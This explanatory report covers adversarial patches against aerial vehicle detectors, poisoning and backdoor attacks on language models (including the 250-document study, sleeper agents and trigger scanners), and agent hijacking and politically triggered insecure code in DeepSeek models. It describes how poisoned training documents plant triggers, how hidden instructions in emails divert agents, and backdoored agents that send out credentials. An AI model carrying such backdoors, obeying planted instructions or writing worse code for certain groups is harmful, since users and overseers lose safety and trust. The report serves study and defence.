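The early attacks edited image files, which an enemy usually can't do to a drone's camera feed. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that some still fooled a classifier. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that printing and photography weakened the effect, and that other researchers found changes in distance and angle weakened it further.

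Later attackers therefore looked for patterns that raise the average loss over many simulated views rather than one. In 2017 Brown and colleagues made a printed patch that could change a classifier's output in almost any scene. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. In 2019 Thys and colleagues used a printed cardboard square to hide people from a detector.

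Du and colleagues ran one of the first such tests from the air. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find cars in overhead images. They then designed patterns using full knowledge of the model and photographs of the test sites, printed them on paper and tried them on three cars. One design was a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and the other was a set of strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

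The researchers measured the detector's objectness score, which rates its confidence that an object is present from 0 to 1. In the side street, roof patterns cut the average score to between 20 and 34% of its normal value. Ground strips cut it to 43% for a grey car but only to 75% for a white one. In the car park, roof patterns cut the three cars' scores to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal. In one of the street views, a car's score fell from 0.914 without a pattern to 0.288 with strips around it, well below the 0.5 normally needed for the detector to report a car.

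The outdoor test found effects on real cars, but it compared patterned cars only with bare ones. When Du and colleagues pasted random patterns into images on a computer, the scores fell by 22 to 51%, compared with 71 to 88% for the patterns they had designed. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore come from covering a roof with any busy pattern.

A newer study on the same detector and street makes this clearer. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patterns into images and measured mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. (Their table of outdoor results repeats the figures from Du and colleagues, so it does not count as a second outdoor test.)

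| Images | No pattern | Random roof pattern | Designed roof pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| With simulated weather | 34.2% | 16.5% | 7.1% |

In Woo and Lee's results for the roof, a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost on the original images. This suggests that the pattern's design is not the main cause of the drop, although they say it is.

Painting the whole vehicle gives an attacker more surface to use. Liu and colleagues covered a 1:18 scale model in camouflage designed to fool several detectors. They counted a success whenever a detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50%. This happened in 66% of cases with the detectors they had used for the design, and in 71 to 73% with two groups of other detectors. The rates were roughly ten points higher in a driving simulator. Researchers often test on models instead of full-size vehicles,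 though a model indoors is much easier to control than a muddy truck on a road. *R-PGA* (2026), for example, reports its physical tests on a 1:24 toy car.

### Distance, angle and weather

Distance weakens these patterns because the camera records less of their detail. In the simulated tests in *ALLUDE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 65% of cases when the camera circled close to the object and in 45% when it circled further out. Zheng, Sun and colleagues found the same effect with printed patches on people in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). Across 540 phone pictures, the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to nine metres.

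Nine metres, or even sixty, is very close by military standards. Du and colleagues had satellite images in mind, but each pixel from the sharpest commercial satellites covers about 30 centimetres of ground. At that resolution their roof pattern would cover about 11 pixels, which leaves little room for a detailed design. A drone with a good zoom lens would capture much more detail.

The angle from which a pattern works best depends on what it covers. Simulated tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found camouflage less effective from low angles, where the detector could use the tyres and other uncovered parts. Liu and colleagues also saw weaker results from the side. Such camouflage would therefore hide an army better from overhead drones than from a vehicle on the road.

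Bad weather does not reliably protect detectors from attack. *ALLUDE* found no significant effect of weather on the success of attacks, although its experiments did not isolate weather from other conditions. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches against pedestrian detectors worked best in low visibility, perhaps because the detectors already had less visual information to use. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated weather weakened the designed roof pattern, which cut the detector's confidence scores by 64%, compared with 73% without the weather. But the weather alone lowered the detector's precision by 22 points, and adding the pattern reduced it to 7.1%.

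### Adversarial training

The most established defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for a change to an image that raises the model's loss, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under attack. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack.

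The protection lowered ordinary accuracy by eight points. Each training step also took about eight times as much computation, because it included a seven-step attack. The protection covers only the kind of change that the developers chose, so a network that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody tapes a bright square to a roof.

Larger models and more data have improved accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini and colleagues raised this to 75% and reached 62% on ImageNet, where the usual test allows changes only half as large. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that approaching that level would take impractical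 amounts of computing. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

### Randomised smoothing

Defences that do well in tests often fail against an attacker who studies them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and defeated six completely and one partially. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by giving a mathematical guarantee. The version below comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

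The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability of the most common answer and *pB* that of the runner-up. No change with a length below *R* can alter the system's answer, where

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

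In the earlier 10,000-pixel image, a change of 0.01 in every pixel has a length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, which is too large for the guarantee to cover. Changing each of the 400 pixels in a patch on 4% of the image by 0.5 gives a length of 10, more than fifteen times the certified radius. Stronger noise can extend the guarantee, but it also obscures the object, so accuracy falls.

Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of length 0.5. Carlini and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a separate model before classification. The method is also slow, since Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies to certify one image. They estimated the probabilities from a sample, so each guarantee had a small chance of being wrong.

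### Defences against patches

Other defences look for the patch and remove or blur it. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 of these defences against 13 kinds of attack on 11 person detectors. Without a defence, average precision under attack was 31%. The three best defences raised it to about 76%. One of them, PAD, took around 30 seconds per image, far too long for live video, and in outdoor tests it sometimes mistook people for patches.

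Attackers who knew how the defences worked could get past many of them. Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, were weaker attacks that left the detectors with an average precision above 70%, but most defences improved that by only a few points. Retraining the defences on a larger collection of patches brought an average gain of 15 points. Two of the eleven defences offered mathematical guarantees, but only for a limited number of patches of a limited size. In a test with one patch, their precision was around 70%, compared with 85% or more for the best defences without guarantees.

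### GARD and SABER

The US military's research agency, DARPA, started its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because most defences worked only against the particular attacks they were designed to stop. DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with a stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and better ways to test those defences.

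DARPA's *GARD* page lists four products, all open to outside researchers. Armory is a virtual testbed for repeatable trials of attacks and defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, existed before GARD, and the programme set out to develop it into a standard tool (DARPA, 2021). APRICOT contains about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Google contributed a set of deliberately flawed defences for researchers to practise finding weaknesses. These make it harder to publish a defence that works only against weak attacks. None of the four is a general defence, and the results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that nobody had one in 2025.

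DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), examines how much of this matters in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and to run a series of exercises against autonomous ground and air vehicles that the US could deploy within one to three years.

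SABER covers models that classify or detect, not language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer that runs a model also counts as a valid attack. This is sensible because an enemy would not care whether a deceptive pattern or a hacked processor made a drone fail.

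### Cheaper ways to deceive

Sceptics can reasonably question why an army would use these patterns, since nets, smoke and inflatable tanks work without knowledge of the enemy's model and can fool human analysts too. A brightly patterned roof may hide a truck from software but draw the attention of anyone watching the video. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that ordinary threats, such as software flaws and insiders, are often more serious than attacks aimed at the AI itself.

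The objection is right about costs and probably right about most of today's battlefields. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, blamed camouflage, not adversarial patterns, for the targets that automatic systems miss. But designed patterns could help protect large objects that are hard to cover, such as ships and parked aircraft, and could be useful to an enemy who has captured a drone or knows which public model it uses. *Generating Adversarial Patches for Physical Camouflage* (2025), a review from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, treats patches as a promising way to hide sensitive military equipment from automated surveillance.

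Cheap deception can also exploit some of the same weaknesses. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles in bold stripes, like the dazzle camouflage on First World War ships, which could hide them from Ukrainian drones. Painting stripes requires no access to a model, and the aerial tests show that even random patterns can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. The AI experts in Chapple's report expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine's developers can retrain their models on photographs of striped trucks, though Russian crews can repaint a truck in an afternoon.

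## 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training data

Painted stripes and printed patches work against a trained model. An attacker can also act earlier, by planting material in the training data. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden behaviour. The number was about the same for small models and ones more than twenty times larger. In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

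### Poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a poisoning attack as interference with a model during training. The attacker either controls part of the training data (data poisoning) or changes the model itself (model poisoning). Some attackers want to ruin the model's performance in general, and others want wrong answers to a few chosen inputs. A model with a backdoor works normally except when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes the model do what the attacker chose.

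In 2017, Gu and colleagues put backdoors into image classifiers by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The classifiers then assigned any image with the patch to the category the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues created this weakness during training, whereas the printed patches that hide cars exploit one the detector already has.

Vassilev and colleagues describe only a few poisoning attacks outside laboratories. In 2016, users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to make the service misclassify that type of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from what people sent them. A language model learns mostly from text collected beforehand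 by developers, so an attacker has to get documents into that collection.

### The experiment

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, following a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

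The planted documents were meant to give the model a harmless hidden behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training for that task.

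The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. To separate the effects of model size and the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

They measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

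perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A text in which every token has a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. In random text the probabilities are much lower, so the perplexity is much higher. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly deteriorated.

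The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. When it succeeded, it raised perplexity by more than 200, while text generated without the trigger stayed normal. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. This gap nearly disappeared with 500 documents. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be lower than 250.

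### Why a fixed number matters

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant backdoors. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so they could not tell whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned documents or on their number. If it depended on the share, an attacker would need far more poisoned documents for a larger model, because larger models are normally trained on more text.

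The planted documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
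|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 520 billion (not tested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | 6.5 million |

The last row uses an estimate of training needs that Vassilev and colleagues cite. One person could write 250 documents, but 6.5 million would take a huge operation. No one knows whether 250 would still be enough at that size.

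Clean text does little to weaken the effect of the poisoned documents, probably because it almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't train the model to stop responding to it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening that does occur.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued pretraining Pythia, a publicly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples of this switch. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

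The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. With a set of 1,000 examples, making each training step sixteen times larger cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

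### What the experiment left open

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to create backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safety rules, and that the same pattern may not hold for those backdoors. The largest model in the experiment was also far smaller than today's largest models.

The team put the documents into the training data themselves, which a real attacker would have to do from outside. Anthropic argues that getting this access, not the number of documents, was always the attacker's main difficulty. But publishers often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its pages. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. Developers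 filter the text they collect, though, and documents full of random tokens would probably be easy to remove.

Later work has studied more harmful behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in an agent, a language model that can operate other software. The agent worked normally, but if the system date was in 2026, it also sent login credentials to an outsider. The researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning an openly available model, so the result does not show that a few web pages could plant such a backdoor.

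### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Benchmarks measure accuracy on ordinary questions, which do not contain the trigger. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned version of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version. *Winter Soldier* (2025) also found no significant difference between clean and poisoned models, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters.

In one test by Souly and colleagues, a tester who compared only benchmark scores would have chosen a model with a backdoor over a clean one. The team fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 and the other with none. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned copy 75% and the clean copy 50%. The team suggests that the poisoned copy did better than the clean one because its training data were more varied.

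Finding a trigger by trial and error is hopeless without a way to narrow the search. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything is much easier to notice, because it lowers the scores developers already monitor.

### Whether later training removes it

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Simulated safety training worked much better. With at least 100 examples, it cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia.

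Those examples were German questions with English answers, so they trained the model directly against the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who did not know what the attacker wanted could not choose examples so well.

Other results are less encouraging. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents, and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. However, they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to poisoned pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and found that backdoors that made models output gibberish survived later training, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

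Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one method that trains a model to behave well even when its internal signals are disturbed. This method improved removal in the models tested and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

### Provenance records and filtering

A provenance record shows where each piece of training data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The publisher of a dataset can compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and developers can check the hash after downloading the file. This detects a page that an attacker replaced after the publisher recorded it, for example by buying the domain, but not a page that was already poisoned. If someone later finds a backdoor, good records can also help investigators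 trace it to the documents that caused it.

False alarms do less harm in filtering than in target detection, because a developer who wrongly discards 0.1% of the clean text will hardly notice the loss. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. The attacker can respond by planting more, and would need 2,500 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 90%.

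A filter also has to detect the poisoned documents. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and are less effective against stealthy attacks. *Winter Soldier* shows that models can be trained to respond to secret prompts that never appear in the training data, so searching for those prompts would find nothing.

### Scanning finished models

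Someone who downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and the scanner relies on this.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings and collects pieces of text that keep recurring. It then places each candidate trigger *x* in front of some ordinary prompts and computes a score:

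*L*(*x*) = average of (*γL*ₐ + *δL*ₑ + *ζL*_d)

*L*ₐ measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A real trigger tends to get little attention, because the model handles it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *L*ₑ measures the randomness of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. *L*_d measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The Greek letters are weights, and a low total suggests a trigger. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

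The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the original trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The researchers also ran two rival scanners on many of the models with the fixed-sentence backdoor.

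| Model | Poisoned copies | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |

The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same hidden behaviour, so they are a narrow test of the scanner. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time. Even a 1% rate would be a problem in a large library. If ten of 10,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of them and wrongly flag 100 clean ones.

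Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner cannot examine a model that customers reach only over the internet, and it works best on triggers with fixed wording and a fixed response. But *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation, or to fine-tuning of the model.

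*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A trigger based on a topic therefore seems to leak much less than a fixed phrase, but the researchers used one setting where Microsoft used 510, so they did not test the full scanner.

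Some researchers doubt that a general scanner is possible. A forum post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because models are full of harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when told to. Vassilev and colleagues support part of this argument by citing a mathematical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data. Microsoft's scanner assumes that a backdoored model has memorised the poisoned data and shows unusual internal signals, and its results show that these assumptions are often enough to find simple backdoors. An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so approximate versions of it would not help the defender.

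### Watching a model in use

Another approach is to detect the model's reaction when the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers could detect from a model's internal signals when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal prompt, the classifiers rated the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a method that compares a model's answers with its normal ones, but the method was tested on only one backdoored model.

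Detecting a trigger does not always make it possible to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some of these features did not control the backdoor behaviour, although switching off certain others suppressed it.

Vassilev and colleagues also advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do. On a similar principle, the defences in *SilentCall* inspect the commands an agent sends to other software. Such checks can block an attempt to send out a password even if nobody knows the trigger, but they offer little protection when the harmful output is bad advice to a person.

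## Adopting another developer's model, with DeepSeek as the example

Most organisations that use language models start from a base model, a general-purpose model that another developer has trained, and adapt it or build software around it. They inherit its flaws, even if nobody has planted a backdoor. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful example because US officials and security researchers have tested its models closely since it released R1 in January 2025.

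### What comes with a base model

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own computers and train it further. Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data private. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a data sheet for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists the collection and labelling of its training data as "Undisclosed". Adopters of such a model cannot search the data for gaps, labelling errors or poisoned documents.

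The developer also decides which answers to reward in training and which requests the model should refuse. Some of these decisions follow the law of the developer's country. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) cites Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid them from producing content that could undermine national unity.

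Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), these include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb uses servers in the United States, which affects who can see the customers' data but does not remove anything the model learned in Alibaba's training.

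The Airbnb details come from an investigation by the US House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). The committees warn that a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They oppose American dependence on Chinese technology, but renaming could hide the origin of a model from any country.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

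The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and other agencies. The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark.

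One set of tests covered agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as putting malicious instructions into material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

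A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which are very different risks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one absolute figure from the full evaluation. Agents built on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model sent none.

CAISI also asked the models political questions and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the US models, though the absolute rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports V3.1's rate at 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese. Such narratives would hardly matter to a company that uses the model to write code, but they could mislead an intelligence analyst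 who uses it to summarise Chinese news about Taiwan.

The two weaknesses probably have different causes. The narratives fit the legal requirements on Chinese developers. The hijacking results could reflect too little training to resist such attacks, which would leave a model from any country vulnerable.

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". Outsiders cannot repeat the tests that use private benchmarks, but they can download the same DeepSeek models and run their own hijacking tests.

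### Later Chinese models

CAISI has since evaluated several other Chinese open-weight models, but most of its reports leave out hijacking, state narratives or both.

| Model and developer | Date of report | Hijacking | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | R1-0528 12 times as likely as US models | Four times as many as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
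| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

The percentages for Kimi K2 Thinking are the share of Party talking points that its answers agreed with. CAISI found the model about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, but much less censored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in its first DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

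GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than the early DeepSeek models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When the testers used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US ones. So neither Chinese origin nor open weights make a model easy to hijack.

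The comparison with closed models is slightly uneven. CAISI tested the US models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because someone who downloads it would have to add their own. The results fairly compare what customers receive, but they do not isolate the effect of each model's training.

CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the earlier hijacking results as politically motivated. In 2025 it found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that V4 Pro's abilities were about eight months behind those of the leading US models.

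### Sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, a US security software company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Its researchers ran the downloaded model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not have affected the results.

The team wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. With each task, they gave the model a line describing it as a helpful assistant that generates code. They varied that line by adding a client, such as a cybersecurity company, a political or geographical detail, such as "based in Taiwan", or both. None of these additions was relevant to the task. The team sent each task five times with each of 121 wordings, a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second language model graded the code from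 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

When the prompt included no added details, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. Adding that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised the rate to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also made the code less secure.

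In one example, the researchers asked R1 for a program to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when the request had no political content. When they added that the client was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, used an insecure method to read customers' data and produced invalid PHP. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task before refusing.

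CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Party's line may have had the side effect of linking words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to much broader bad behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for the Islamic State militant group had nearly twice as many flaws as usual, which fits this explanation. Developers everywhere have reasons to train their models to treat that group as dangerous, so the effect may not be limited to Chinese politics.

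To a user, the effect would look much like a backdoor, but there may be no planted documents to find and remove.

### How well the result holds up

The 27.2% figure comes from 250 answers (50 tasks sent five times each), so sampling error alone could move it by about 5.5 points either way. If 120 harmless wordings were tested at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about six would appear to have an effect by chance. Chance does not easily explain the pattern of results for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in concern about insecure code, so independent replication matters.

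The one published attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches. The closest to the original used 20 tasks, two of CrowdStrike's sensitive wordings and a neutral one, with five answers to each. A language model graded the code, and the sensitive wordings made no noticeable difference. Simpler yes-or-no grading also showed no noticeable difference, and neither did a test on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model. In the fourth approach, strongly anti-Party wording did not seem to affect R1's general programming ability.

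This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The closest attempt produced only 100 answers per wording. With so few, a gap of eight points would appear by chance about one time in six. A tester would need roughly 400 per wording to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 19% to 27%. gersonkroiz also had no background in security and points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

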